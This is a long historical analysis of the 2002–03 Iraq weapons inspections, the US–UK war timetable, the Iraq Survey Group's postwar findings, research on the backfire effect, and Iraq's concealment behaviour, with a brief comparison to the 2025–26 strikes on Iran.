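By July 2002 the head of MI6, Richard Dearlove, thought Washington had more or less decided on war. Rycroft's minutes of a meeting that month record his impression from a recent visit there that "Military action was now seen as inevitable." Dearlove said Bush wanted to justify it by combining terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, "but the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, called the case "thin", because Iraq was not threatening its neighbours and had less capability in weapons of mass destruction than Libya, North Korea or Iran. He proposed an ultimatum to let the inspectors back in, which would also help to justify force legally. Blair said it would make a big difference if Saddam Hussein refused. Ministers at that meeting valued inspections at least partly because Iraq might reject them.

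The minutes are second-hand evidence of American intentions because they record a British spy chief's impression of his talks. The word "fixed" could mean either "arranged" or "rigged". The minutes also record the defence secretary's view that the Americans had not yet made a decision. Bush conveyed much the same message through Rice in August.

The evidence from 2003 is stronger. Manning wrote a memorandum of Bush and Blair's meeting in the Oval Office on 31 January. The Nation's *A New Downing Street Memo*, citing the New York Times, reports that Bush was determined to invade even if inspectors found no weapons. He talked of provoking Iraq, for instance by painting an American surveillance plane in UN colours in the hope that the Iraqis would fire on it. On 16 March Cheney said that even if Saddam Hussein gave up everything, "we have to assume tomorrow he would be right back in business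 again". He could think of no acceptable outcome in which Saddam Hussein stayed in power, so no report from Blix or ElBaradei could have satisfied him.

Cheney argued for preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects a rival to be more dangerous later. He said war would be "cheaper and less costly" now than in a year or two or three, when Iraq might have nuclear weapons. His argument depended mainly on what Iraq would have in the future, which a search that found no weapons in March 2003 could only partly answer.

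In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro develop a formal theory of preventive war and apply it to Iraq. In their model, a weaker state decides whether to invest in weapons that would sharply change the balance of power. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of attack deters the weaker state and there is peace. If the rival can't see it, the weaker state may be tempted to arm in secret, and the stronger one may attack on suspicion alone. Mistaken wars are therefore possible even when both sides are rational. The stronger state is more willing to take that risk when it expects to lose little in the war and thinks the new weapons would be very dangerous.

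This explains why the United States might attack without proof better than it explains the timing of the attack. In the model, uncertainty about secret weapons causes the war, and inspectors were reducing that uncertainty week by week, most of all about nuclear weapons, where the feared change in power was greatest. Long-term monitoring could also have addressed Cheney's worry about the future, but he assumed that the world would soon stop paying attention. That was a reasonable fear after the 1990s, though it was a prediction about the Security Council's resolve, and the inspectors had no evidence about that.

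Leaders accused Iraq of having banned weapons because they sincerely but wrongly believed it did, and much of the certainty they expressed came from using intelligence selectively. Neither explanation requires that they knew the weapons did not exist. But the commitment to removing Saddam Hussein best explains why the inspectors' results made so little difference in Washington.

### "Months" against a date in March

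The military and the inspectors were on different timetables. In the table, the 27 January remarks come from the White House's *Excerpts from the Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer, January 27, 2003* (2003), and the bombing date comes from the New York Times report of Manning's memorandum, as 911plus quotes it.

| Date in 2003 | Washington and its allies | Inspectors and their supporters |
|---|---|---|
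| 27 January | The process "is running out of time" | ElBaradei wanted a few more months |
| 31 January | Bombing pencilled in for 10 March | – |
| 24 February | Draft resolution: Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity | France and Russia proposed a progress report 120 days after the Council adopted a work programme |
| 7 March | Draft deadline of 17 March | Blix needed "months" and would have the work programme ready later in March |

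If the Council had adopted the work programme at the end of March, the 120 days would have run until late July. The American, British and Spanish draft gave Iraq ten days. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the Council had to conclude within that time that Iraq was cooperating fully and handing over all banned weapons and all information about any it had already destroyed. If Iraq had no banned weapons left, it could have supplied only the information, and inspectors could hardly have checked it in ten days.

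There was a good argument for keeping up military pressure. John Scarlett, the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, predicted in July 2002 that Saddam Hussein would let inspectors back in only when he thought the threat of attack was real. Iraq's cooperation did improve as the American army gathered in the Gulf. But the inspections depended on that threat, and their time was limited because the army could not wait there indefinitely.

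The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the US administration had "entirely" driven the timing of the war, and that Blair had accepted its timetable by the end of January. It judged that diplomatic options remained in March and war was not yet a last resort. Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's ambassador to the UN at the time, thought the inspectors had had too little time. The Irish Times' *US 'followed own Iraq timetable'* reports that he nevertheless remained convinced that Iraq had been hiding something.

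The findings did matter to other governments. The Iraq Inquiry reports that in March 2003 most members of the Security Council were not persuaded that inspections had achieved all they could. As a result, the United States and Britain went to war without the resolution they had sought.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the two countries went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had told the Senate that US agencies judged Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, although it had more enriched uranium than any other state without one. The IAEA reported in May that Iran had over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. On 12 June, the day before Israel attacked, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach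 of its safeguards obligations. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said a few days later that it had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. When reporters reminded President Donald Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he answered, "I don't care what she said," and said Iran had been very close to having a weapon. In 2003 American leaders had sided with their own agencies against the inspectors, but Trump overruled a judgement that his agencies and the inspectors broadly shared. The danger was also more tangible than in Iraq, because inspectors had measured the uranium and the dispute was over what Iran meant to do with it. After the bombing Iran kept inspectors out of the damaged sites, and by November 2025 the IAEA could no longer verify the stockpile, so it could offer much less reassurance before the second war than before the first.

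## What did the search after the invasion show about the inspectors' accuracy?

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group (ISG) searched Iraq for sixteen months and confirmed almost everything the UN inspectors had reported. Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed nearly all its hidden chemical weapons in 1991, and had given up its biological programme by 1996. The inspectors had missed some missile designs, a few small laboratories and thousands of old chemical shells, and had wrongly presumed that Iraq might still have a large stock of anthrax.

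### How the search worked

American troops began looking for weapons during the invasion. In *Finding the Truth*, Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM who later led the search, recalls that the Pentagon asked former UNSCOM inspectors for advice in September 2002. The inspectors recommended an investigation that relied on help from Iraqis. The war planners instead gave the job to a military unit that followed the army from one suspected site to the next, and it found no stocks of weapons.

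In May 2003 the Pentagon and the CIA set up the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) to run a proper investigation. Major General Keith Dayton organised it, and George Tenet chose David Kay, who had led some of the IAEA's confrontational inspections in Iraq in 1991, to direct the search. The Defense Intelligence Agency funded it generously, and Britain and Australia sent experts. About 1,600 people worked for the group, including those who handled supplies, housing and meals. At least four American soldiers died on its missions, according to a note Duelfer added to the group's findings in March 2005.

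The search teams started with a list of more than 500 suspected sites that the American military and intelligence agencies had drawn up before the war. They found no stockpiles, and looters had reached many of the sites first. The UN inspectors had an advantage here because they had seen the buildings intact. Postwar tips were almost never useful, and many were attempts to win a reward.

The ISG then turned to documents and interviews, which UN inspectors had never been able to use freely. Troops had seized thousands of boxes of documents, and hundreds of linguists sorted and summarised them. Some of the most promising documents about weapons were forgeries. Interviewers questioned hundreds of Iraqis, including ministers and weapons managers whom American forces were holding at Baghdad airport. After soldiers captured Saddam Hussein on 13 December 2003, one FBI agent talked to him for several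 hours a day over several months. Analysts compared his answers with those of his ministers.

The prisoners had reasons to lie. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent*, many feared prosecution, avoided sensitive subjects and blamed people who were dead or abroad. Scientists who were still free became harder to reach after American officials publicly suggested that they might stand trial, and later because they feared revenge from insurgents. But Saddam Hussein could no longer punish anyone for talking, as he could when Blix asked for private interviews.

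According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, Kay said in his interim report of October 2003 that he had found remnants of old programmes, including a secret network of laboratories, but no weapons and no sign of an active programme. He concluded that there was no stockpile, left Iraq in December and resigned in January 2004. Duelfer replaced him and concentrated on why Iraq had built or destroyed its weapons. Many of his analysts found this difficult and kept going back to test the agencies' pre-war claims.

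Duelfer published the main findings on 30 September 2004, and the last additions followed in April 2005. The findings are more credible because they embarrassed the government that paid for them, which had gone to war over the weapons and would have welcomed evidence of them.

### What the ISG found

The ISG judged that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, after the Gulf War. It found no concerted effort to restart the programme, and concluded that Iraq's ability to do so had steadily decayed.

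Iraq had also destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991, most of them in July. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), Iraqi officials said they did so because of an inspection that June led by Kay, whom Washington sent to find the weapons in 2003. Soldiers fired warning shots over his team's heads, but the inspectors got pictures of hidden uranium enrichment equipment, and the Iraqi leadership feared another war. Mahmud Bilal, the scientist who directed the destruction, said he was ordered to get rid of every hidden chemical and biological weapon within 48 hours.

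The ISG admitted that it depended heavily on Bilal's account, which was a weakness. UN inspectors had confirmed parts of it in the 1990s by digging up the remains, but nobody could verify the rest. The ISG found no credible sign that Iraq had made chemical weapons since, but it thought Iraq could probably have produced large amounts of mustard gas within three to six months of deciding to.

Iraq appears to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, but it kept its main plant, Al Hakam, and greatly expanded it until 1994. The ISG judged that Iraq gave up the programme in late 1995, when its economy was at its weakest and another discovery could have ruined its chances of escaping sanctions. UN inspectors supervised the destruction of Al Hakam in 1996. The ISG found no direct evidence of biological weapons work for military purposes after that.

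Missiles were the exception. Iraq had built the Al Samoud 2, which exceeded the range allowed by the UN, and had drawn up plans for three ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres and a cruise missile with a range of 1,000 kilometres. None of the planned missiles reached production. The ISG found no evidence of the Scud-type missiles that American agencies had believed Iraq was hiding.

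The ISG also concluded that Saddam Hussein meant to rebuild some of his banned weapons once sanctions ended, concentrating on missiles and battlefield chemical weapons. The evidence for this is weaker, because he had no written plan and no group working on one. The ISG relied on his infrequent remarks and on what his lieutenants understood him to want. It also traced oil money into the state arms industry, though Iraq needed that industry for ordinary weapons too.

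Duelfer defended the ISG's conclusion that Saddam Hussein wanted to build weapons later by arguing that in Iraq "the absence of evidence was not the same as evidence of absence", because Saddam Hussein did not always put sensitive decisions in writing. He was right that a search of the archives might not have turned up such a plan even if one existed. But the lack of a written plan is not evidence that there was one, so the case for the conclusion rests mainly on the interviews. Even if the ISG was right, inspectors could not have found that intention by searching buildings in 2003.

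### Scoring the inspectors

The table compares the inspectors' main statements with the ISG's findings.

| What the inspectors said in 2003 | What the ISG found | Were they right? |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA: no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme | The programme ended in 1991 | Yes |
| IAEA: no evidence that the aluminium tubes were for anything except rockets | Rockets were the best explanation | Yes |
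| UNMOVIC: no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its chemical and biological programmes | No credible sign of chemical production after 1991, and no direct evidence of military biological work after 1996 | Yes, for the period they were inspecting |
| UNMOVIC: no evidence of mobile biological plants | None found | Almost certainly |
| UNMOVIC: traffic at a munitions depot could have been routine | Plausible innocent explanations for activity at 11 suspected depots | Very probably |
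| UNMOVIC: the Al Samoud 2 could exceed 150 kilometres | The same | Yes |
| UNMOVIC: no significant quantities of banned items apart from the Al Samoud 2 | No stockpile, but some old shells, with thousands more found later | Yes for usable stocks, no for leftovers |
| UNMOVIC: a strong presumption that Iraq had not destroyed about 10,000 litres of anthrax | Iraq had probably destroyed its anthrax but lied about the details | No |

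The inspectors were most accurate about what they had examined themselves. Their one serious mistake was to infer from records and Iraq's unconvincing story that Iraq still had anthrax. UNMOVIC was right to distrust the story, because Iraqi staff had hidden how they moved and destroyed their biological agents in 1991 and admitted this only several months after the invasion. One scientist told the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) that Iraq had destroyed three tons of anthrax at Al Aziziyah, a site where it had declared destroying bombs. Iraq was probably lying about anthrax that no longer existed, although the ISG could not prove that all of it was gone.

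The inspectors were almost certainly right about mobile plants, though some doubt remains because biological work is easy to hide. Duelfer thought any future surprise would most likely involve biological weapons, but he judged it "very unlikely" that mobile plants had escaped the search. So many of the people involved were in custody or available for questioning that he expected somebody would have given a concrete hint.

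The inspectors were right that Iraq had no nuclear programme and no new nerve gas, but an inspector who never searched could have reported the same. Because Iraq had no such programmes, the ISG's findings can't be used to judge how likely the inspectors were to detect one. Their nuclear search still has to be judged by its methods, such as water sampling and seals. The banned items that did exist are a better test of what the inspectors could detect.

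### What the inspectors missed

UNMOVIC and the IAEA did not find:

- **Secret laboratories.** Iraq's intelligence service ran a network of undeclared laboratories to test poisons, some of them on people, mainly for its own operations.
- **Bacterial cultures.** An Iraqi official kept some of the seed stocks from which Iraq could have grown biological agents. The ISG recovered them in 2003.
- **Nuclear keepsakes.** In two cases, scientists had kept documents and technology for enriching uranium. They seem to have acted on their own, expecting the work to resume one day.
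- **Missile plans.** Iraq had never told the inspectors about its designs for longer-range missiles.

These were small items that Iraq could have kept in ordinary rooms or private homes, where inspectors had little chance of finding them. None was a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

The laboratories come closest to supporting the pre-war fears. Some sources told the ISG that staff had planned to make mustard gas and sarin there. The Iraq Inquiry adds that the laboratories researched biological agents for assassinations until the mid-1990s. The ISG found no evidence that they were producing chemical or biological weapons agents. But the ISG's own negative finding was fairly weak, because the Iraqis had cleaned out many of the sites or looters had stripped them.

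The ISG also failed to settle the fate of the 550 mustard gas shells that Iraq claimed to have lost. Most officials said that fire had destroyed them near Karbala. But Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the former minister for military industry, said that an elite guard unit still had all 550 in early 2003, and that a committee had decided to declare them just before the invasion. One colleague remembered the committee discussing the shells, but in connection with the fires. Another remembered no discussion of shells at the place Huwaysh named. Since the ISG could not trace the shells even when the United States occupied the country and held many of its former leaders, Iraq's own failure to account for them in 2003 was weaker evidence of a hidden stock than it had seemed.

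### The old chemical shells

Between May and September 2004, the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) recovered dozens of chemical munitions, including a sarin shell that insurgents had tried to use as a roadside bomb. All of them appeared to date from before the 1991 war. The ISG warned that more might turn up and that it could not rule out a few large caches. Its experts had thoroughly examined fewer than one in 400 of Iraq's more than 10,000 weapons caches, and had seen at most about a tenth of the country's munitions.

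The warning was justified. In 2006 American troops dug up more than 2,400 nerve-agent rockets at a former Republican Guard compound. The New York Times reported in 2014 that, between 2004 and 2011, American troops had secretly reported finding roughly 5,000 chemical warheads, shells and bombs. The newspaper based this on interviews and heavily censored intelligence documents, because the American government had not made the scale of the finds public. It identified 17 American service members and seven Iraqi police officers who had been exposed to nerve or mustard agents. American officials said the true number of exposed troops was slightly higher, but the official count was secret.

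American troops did find chemical weapons in Iraq, and the 1991 ceasefire had banned them. A former sergeant who was present when mustard shells burned two soldiers in his company told The New York Times that he loved hearing people say there had been no chemical weapons in Iraq. "There were plenty," he said. But the shells don't support the American agencies' claim in 2002 that Iraq was making chemical weapons and had probably added much of its stock in the past year. Participants told the newspaper that Iraq had made all the munitions before 1991. Many were so rusty that troops could not easily tell they were chemical, and most would not have worked as designed.

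The ISG's evidence also does not suggest that Iraq was planning to use the shells. The ISG found no credible evidence that any field units knew of plans to use chemical weapons against the invasion. The Iraqi government may also have been unaware of some of the shells.

In January 2003 Blix had worried that the empty warheads in the bunker might be the tip of an iceberg. The inspectors had found 18 such munitions, and troops reported roughly 5,000 over the following years, but these were mostly left over from Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s.

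If only one of the 10,000 caches had contained chemical rockets, ISG experts choosing caches at random would have had less than one chance in 400 of checking the right one. But they concentrated on the places where an army preparing to use chemical weapons would probably have kept them. From a list of 104 ammunition sites around Baghdad, they picked 26, using signs such as nearby artillery that could fire chemical rounds. They ruled out 18 after studying reports and pictures, mostly because the sites were empty or destroyed, or held something that did not look like chemical weapons, and they visited the other eight. Finding nothing there was fairly strong evidence against a stockpile ready for use, but it revealed very little about whether forgotten shells remained.

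The ISG was probably too confident in believing that American troops had not accidentally destroyed any chemical shells while blowing up some 243,000 tons of captured munitions. In August 2008, soldiers near Taji blew up a pile of old shells and noticed only afterwards that other shells in the crater contained mustard gas. Troops could have made the same mistake earlier without realising it.

### Did Iraq send its weapons to Syria?

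Some supporters of the war thought that Iraq had moved its weapons to Syria before the invasion. A defence of this theory in National Review cites James Clapper, who ran the agency that interprets American satellite pictures. In October 2003 Clapper said that heavy traffic into Syria just before the invasion had led him to believe that weapons material had "unquestionably" left Iraq. But satellite pictures could not show what the vehicles were carrying, and analysts had already misread lorries at Iraqi depots. Many people also had ordinary reasons to leave a country that was about to be invaded.

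The ISG also had reports of material leaving Iraq and evidence that a Syrian security officer had started a discussion about possible cooperation on banned weapons, according to an extract from its findings in the Daily Alert. Its investigators thought the reports credible enough to pursue, but worsening violence stopped their work. Fox News' *Iraq WMD Inspectors End Search, Find Nothing* adds that the Iraqis they questioned gave them nothing to support the theory.

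The ISG judged it "unlikely" that Iraq had officially transferred weapons material to Syria, but could not rule out "unofficial movement of limited WMD-related materials". Lewis (2005) quotes the ISG's warning that even a full investigation would probably not have settled the matter. According to The Independent, Duelfer wrote that the search as a whole had gone as far as feasible.

If Iraq destroyed nearly all its weapons in 1991 and made no more, as the ISG concluded, it had no large stock to send to Syria. A large transfer would have been possible only if the ISG was wrong about the destruction or missed years of new production. The ISG left open the possibility of a much smaller transfer, such as somebody taking a few chemicals or pieces of equipment across the border. That would not support the claim that Iraq had hundreds of tonnes of chemical agent.

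### Who believed the new finding?

The ISG's main conclusion was also a negative finding, but governments accepted it much more readily than they had accepted Blix's. The Iraq Inquiry records that the British government accepted that Iraq had been "effectively free from WMD" by the mid-1990s, while insisting that this did not affect the legal case for war. Bush did not dispute that the weapons were missing, but emphasised that Saddam Hussein had kept the knowledge and intention to make them.

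The Iraq Survey Group had better access to people and papers than the inspectors, and it belonged to the governments that had made the accusation. By then, accepting the finding also no longer meant calling off an invasion. It is hard to tell which of these differences did most to get the group's finding accepted.

Many American voters took longer to accept that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction. In October 2004, the month after Duelfer completed his main report, 47 per cent of Republicans believed that Iraq had had them immediately before the invasion. By March 2006 this had fallen to 41 per cent. The political scientists Nyhan and Reifler cite these polls in a 2010 paper on why people hold on to false beliefs.

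In the autumn of 2005, 130 American students read a mock news article about a campaign speech in which Bush defended the war. Some, chosen at random, read a version that also described Duelfer's finding that Iraq had had no stockpiles or active production programme. All the students then rated how far they agreed with a statement that Iraq had had an active programme and large stockpiles just before the invasion, but that Saddam Hussein had hidden or destroyed the weapons before American troops arrived.

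| Group | Agreed without the correction | Agreed with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives (33 students) | 32% | 64% |
| Everyone else (97 students) | 22% | 13% |

The correction seemed to have made conservatives believe more firmly that the weapons had existed, which Nyhan and Reifler called a backfire effect. They suggested that people argue against unwelcome information in their heads and end up with more reasons for their original view. The students had also written about either their own death or watching television, to test whether fear of death made people cling to the belief, but this made no measurable difference.

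The increase was striking, but only 33 conservatives were divided between the two versions, so a handful of answers could account for all of it. The statement was also an odd test of whether people accepted Duelfer's finding, because it included an explanation for the missing weapons. A student could have accepted that searchers had found nothing and still agreed that Iraq had hidden or destroyed the weapons just in time. Reading about the failed search may even have made that explanation seem more relevant.

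Nyhan and Reifler failed to reproduce the effect when they repeated the experiment in the spring of 2006 with a different article and a simpler question. This time the correction made conservatives more likely to accept that Iraq had had no weapons. It failed only with the eight conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important problem. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that conservatives might have cared less about the war by then, or that the simpler wording had left less room for argument. Attributing the article to Fox News or to The New York Times made no significant difference.

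Later research made a general backfire effect look very unlikely. Poynter (2016), an American journalism institute, describes early results from the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, who tested corrections on 36 topics with 8,100 people. Corrections backfired on only one topic, Iraq's weapons, and the effect disappeared when the researchers used simpler wording. The final version of their paper, *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, covered 52 topics and more than 10,100 people, and found no correction that backfired. People moved towards the facts even when the facts were politically inconvenient, though more readily when a correction embarrassed the other side.

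Wood and Porter also told Poynter that they had seen no effect on people's policy preferences. A voter could therefore accept that Iraq had no weapons and still support the war for other reasons.

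## Why did Iraq act as if it had something to hide?

For most of the 1990s Iraq hid its past weapons programmes, the lies it had told about them, and the security apparatus that protected Saddam Hussein. It had also destroyed much of the evidence that the weapons were gone. When it began to cooperate more, in 1995 and again in late 2002, American analysts took the change for a new deception. Scholars still disagree about whether Saddam also wanted his enemies to think he still had the weapons.

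Much of what outsiders now know comes from Saddam Hussein's recordings of meetings with his advisers and from Iraqi official papers, which American troops captured. The CIA also reviewed its own mistakes in *Misreading Intentions*, dated 5 January 2006. It took almost six years to release the document, according to the National Security Archive's *The CIA Iraq 'mea culpa'* (2012). *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012) reports that CIA analysts conceded in the review that Iraq's statements had been "for the most part, accurate" by the end of 1995. The analysts had not spent enough time considering that Iraq might have changed.

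### Destroying the proof along with the weapons

After the 1991 war, Saddam Hussein at first wanted to continue Iraq's weapons work. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's centrifuge research, later recalled an order to resume work at once. But the ceasefire terms carried a threat of renewed war, and Saddam Hussein changed his mind. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of the political scientist Reid Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), uses captured records and memoirs to reconstruct what happened next.

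Iraq planned to declare only what outsiders already knew about and to get rid of the rest. "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already," Hussein Kamel told the scientist who was preparing the nuclear declaration. Getting rid of the undeclared items would, in a sense, make Iraq's false statements true. Iraqi leaders expected the inspections to end quickly, but the inspectors were much more aggressive than they had expected. The leadership "appears to have panicked", according to passages of the CIA review published by Time, and secretly destroyed much of what it had not declared, along with the records.

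This could work only if nobody learned of the undeclared weapons. Once inspectors did, Iraq had to prove it had destroyed the weapons, even though it had carefully removed their traces.

To hide Iraq's centrifuge laboratory at Rashdiya, Obeidi's people stripped the building to its frame, carted away the topsoil and built an exact replica with no detectable enriched uranium. Iraq also hid documents that would have helped its case, on how it had used up and destroyed the propellant for its Scud missiles. It did so because they would also have shown that it had made its own oxidiser, one of the propellant's ingredients, before 1991. This left inspectors without evidence that the propellant was gone.

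Obeidi at first assumed he was protecting a programme that would one day resume. By 1993 he thought the deceptions had become more of a reaction to foreign pressure, since inspectors had taken away most of the machinery. The Iraq Survey Group was more suspicious, and judged that Saddam Hussein had wanted to appear cooperative while preserving the ability to rebuild. Pauly accepts this only for a short period after the war. They agree, however, that Iraq's concealment was out of proportion to what it still had.

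### A confession that made things worse

In May 1995 Saddam Hussein and his advisers discussed how much to admit about biological weapons. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit that there had been a programme, because France and Russia could not defend Iraq while its account had such a large gap. Kamel agreed that some admissions were necessary but advised against disclosing that Iraq had put the agents into weapons. Iraq followed roughly this course in July.

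Within a week of Kamel fleeing, the Iraqi official who dealt with the inspectors had written a report on every weapons programme Kamel knew about, noting which ones Iraq had declared. According to Pauly, Iraq now admitted to all of them. An Iraqi security officer hinted that inspectors should look at Kamel's chicken farm, where officials had just put boxes of documents.

The staging was dishonest because it let Iraq blame Kamel for everything, but the documents were real. The CIA later called the handover "a genuine attempt to come clean on programs albeit while saving face", and judged that major concealment had ended that year. At the time, however, the disclosures made Iraq look like "a successful and efficient deceiver", because they revealed bombs, warheads and spray tanks for biological agents on a scale that nobody had suspected.

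In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer describes how Iraq had to decide how much to reveal when both further revelations and further denial made it unlikely that sanctions would end. The dilemma still applied in 2002, when any new admission of past deception would have strengthened the case for war.

Analysts were right to learn from 1995 that Iraq could hide a large programme for years, but this did not show that it was still hiding anything by 2002. A government that has disclosed all its secrets will look much the same for a while as one that has disclosed only some of them. To tell the difference, analysts would have had to work out what a disarmed Iraq would do next, and by the CIA's own account they hardly tried.

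### Weapons inspectors and Saddam Hussein's bodyguards

After Kamel's revelations, UNSCOM began investigating how Iraq had concealed its programmes. It asked to visit more military sites and Saddam Hussein's palaces, which brought inspectors close to the organisations that kept him in power. A dictator who feared a coup had reason to keep foreigners away from these places whether or not they held weapons. Iraq also had reason to withhold even a list of former weapons factories, since it could be used to choose bombing targets.

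These fears had some basis. Some of Iraq's complaints about spying proved true, and in October 1998 the US Congress passed a law making it American policy to overthrow Saddam Hussein's government. If Iraq was acting on these fears, its refusal to let inspectors into palaces was fairly weak evidence of hidden weapons. This explanation fits the late 1990s, when inspectors were investigating the concealment system itself. It is weaker for the years before 1995, when Iraq was lying about weapons programmes that had certainly existed.

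Pauly accepts that fear for the regime mattered, especially from 1998, but he puts more weight on the "assurance dilemma". A threat works only if the other side believes that giving in will end the punishment, and Saddam Hussein increasingly doubted that it would. In August 1991 he complained to advisers, "I have given them everything", and said Iraq had not received even a piece of bread in return. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, hoping that sanctions would end immediately, but they continued. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, publicly rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons.

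Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and in 1998 he chose the second. At a meeting that year, he also told them that Iraq had no hidden weapons, "not even one screw". This private statement is better evidence than his public denials, though he was capable of lying to his ministers.

### Was he bluffing?

A popular explanation after the invasion was that Saddam Hussein had deliberately left his enemies in doubt. *The Iraqi Perspectives Project*, the US military's study of captured records, supports a version of this, concluding that he was trying to persuade the West that the weapons were gone while letting others believe he still had them. Dupuis, in *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, lists those others as Israel, Iran and anyone at home who might be planning a coup.

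The best evidence in the study comes from Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as "Chemical Ali" for gassing Kurdish civilians. He told American interviewers that someone had asked Saddam Hussein about the weapons at a meeting of Iraq's top leadership. By al-Majid's account, Saddam Hussein said there were none but rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt, because this might encourage Israel to attack. The study also quotes Saddam Hussein's boast to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat that Iraq would not hesitate to use chemical weapons against Israel. But he said this in April 1990, when Iraq did have chemical weapons, so it is not evidence of a later bluff.

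Pauly found no new evidence in the Iraqi records that Iraq was bluffing about banned weapons to frighten Iran. He thinks the bluff theory "needlessly complicates" a simpler story, in which Iraqi leaders lied to the United States and the UN because they feared what would happen if they told the truth. The theory also fits poorly with the fact that Iraq kept saying it had no banned weapons, most elaborately in its 12,000-page declaration of December 2002.

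The two accounts are partly compatible. Iran might have disbelieved Iraq's denials, as Washington did, and Saddam Hussein could have welcomed Iran's doubt without planning it. But the case that he planned it rests heavily on what a prisoner remembered, while the tapes record him and his advisers worrying about sanctions and about what the inspectors already knew. Bluffing was probably a minor motive at most. It explains Iraq's reluctance to remove every doubt better than it explains the secret destruction, the missing papers or the staged discovery at the chicken farm.

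### Officials who did not know

For months after the invasion, several senior Iraqi officials told American interviewers that Iraq might still have hidden weapons, although they had no direct knowledge of any. They reasoned that Iraq had used chemical weapons before, and that the regime was so secretive that another organisation could have had some without their knowing. At least one was also impressed by how sure Western governments were. If anyone had asked him, the CIA could have taken his suspicions as confirmation of its own view, even though its confidence had helped to persuade him.

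Braut-Hegghammer emphasises that Saddam Hussein had difficulty getting his own officials to obey. In her account, subordinates hesitated to tell inspectors anything new, even with permission, because they could not predict how he would react. Her later research, as she describes it in a seminar summary, indicates that in 2002 and 2003 the regime had far more trouble getting officials to cooperate than outsiders realised. UNMOVIC had no way of telling whether a scientist who refused a private interview was following orders or feared that the orders to cooperate were not sincere.

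Pauly builds on her work but thinks it blames Iraqi mismanagement too much, since even a perfectly run bureaucracy would have hesitated to confess if confession brought more punishment. His criticism is fair for the 1990s but less clearly so for the last months before the war, when Saddam Hussein decided to cooperate and his officials carried out that decision badly.

### The order about nerve agents

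By late 2002 Saddam Hussein wanted inspectors to have full access so that President Bush would have no excuse for war, so his officers tried to make sure inspectors would find no remnants of the old programmes. One order told troops to search around a headquarters camp for chemical agents, make sure there were no chemical containers and write a report. Another told them to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they appeared in the radio instructions.

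American intelligence overheard two Republican Guard commanders discussing what was probably this second order or a very similar one. Powell played the recording to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. He pointed out that one officer carefully repeated the instruction to the other, and inferred that the senior officer feared someone might be listening. He paraphrased the order as "Don't give any evidence that we have these horrible agents."

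American military researchers concluded in *The Iraqi Perspectives Project* that the officers had been trying to comply. An army that had once had nerve agents could still mention them in its paperwork, and an inspector who found the words might have taken them as evidence of current weapons. Deleting the words was a clumsy precaution, but both a disarmed army and one hiding nerve gas had a motive to take it. The recorded order was therefore evidence of weapons only to the extent that an armed Iraq was more likely to give it than a disarmed one.

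Powell did not make that comparison. He told the Council that "we know" Iraq had the agents and that "this kind of conversation confirms it". He was citing the recording as evidence of the weapons, but his interpretation of it already assumed that they existed. The military researchers thought that analysts could not have known what the order meant, but the analysts could still have considered an innocent explanation.

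Some other suspicious activity may have had a similar explanation. In January 2003 the ruling Ba'ath Party warned its officials that the Americans might smuggle in lorries carrying chemical agents or biological laboratories and lead the inspectors to them. It ordered detailed searches of lorries at the borders, more patrols on smuggling routes and checks of open warehouses and containers. In satellite images, these searches for planted weapons might have looked much like an effort to move real ones.

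Not everything in the captured papers looks innocent. On 15 December 2002 an Iraqi intelligence officer secretly escorting the inspectors reported that Russian and Turkish scientists at one site had had to hide from them, and asked what to do if the IAEA confronted the scientists. The study concedes that compliance could not explain every such episode, and it agrees with the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam Hussein hoped to restart some programmes after sanctions ended.

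### Why better behaviour did not help

American officials called Iraq's behaviour in the 1990s "cheat and retreat". Iraq would deny something until inspectors produced evidence, then admit only what the evidence showed. The CIA review acknowledged that Iraq's later moves towards openness were "clumsy but genuine", and that analysts either missed them or took them as confirmation that Iraq could hide its programmes. Resistance therefore looked like evidence of hidden weapons, and so did concessions, which suggested that the threat of force had caught Iraq out again and that there was probably more to find.

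Saddam Hussein also misread the Americans. He thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was, according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*. A 2010 article in The Foreign Service Journal suggests that he assumed Washington knew the true state of his weapons programmes. If so, he would have had little reason to think better evidence would change American policy. After the war, captured Iraqi scientists were surprised when a former inspector asked them about the old gaps in the accounts, because they had thought those questions were only a pretext.

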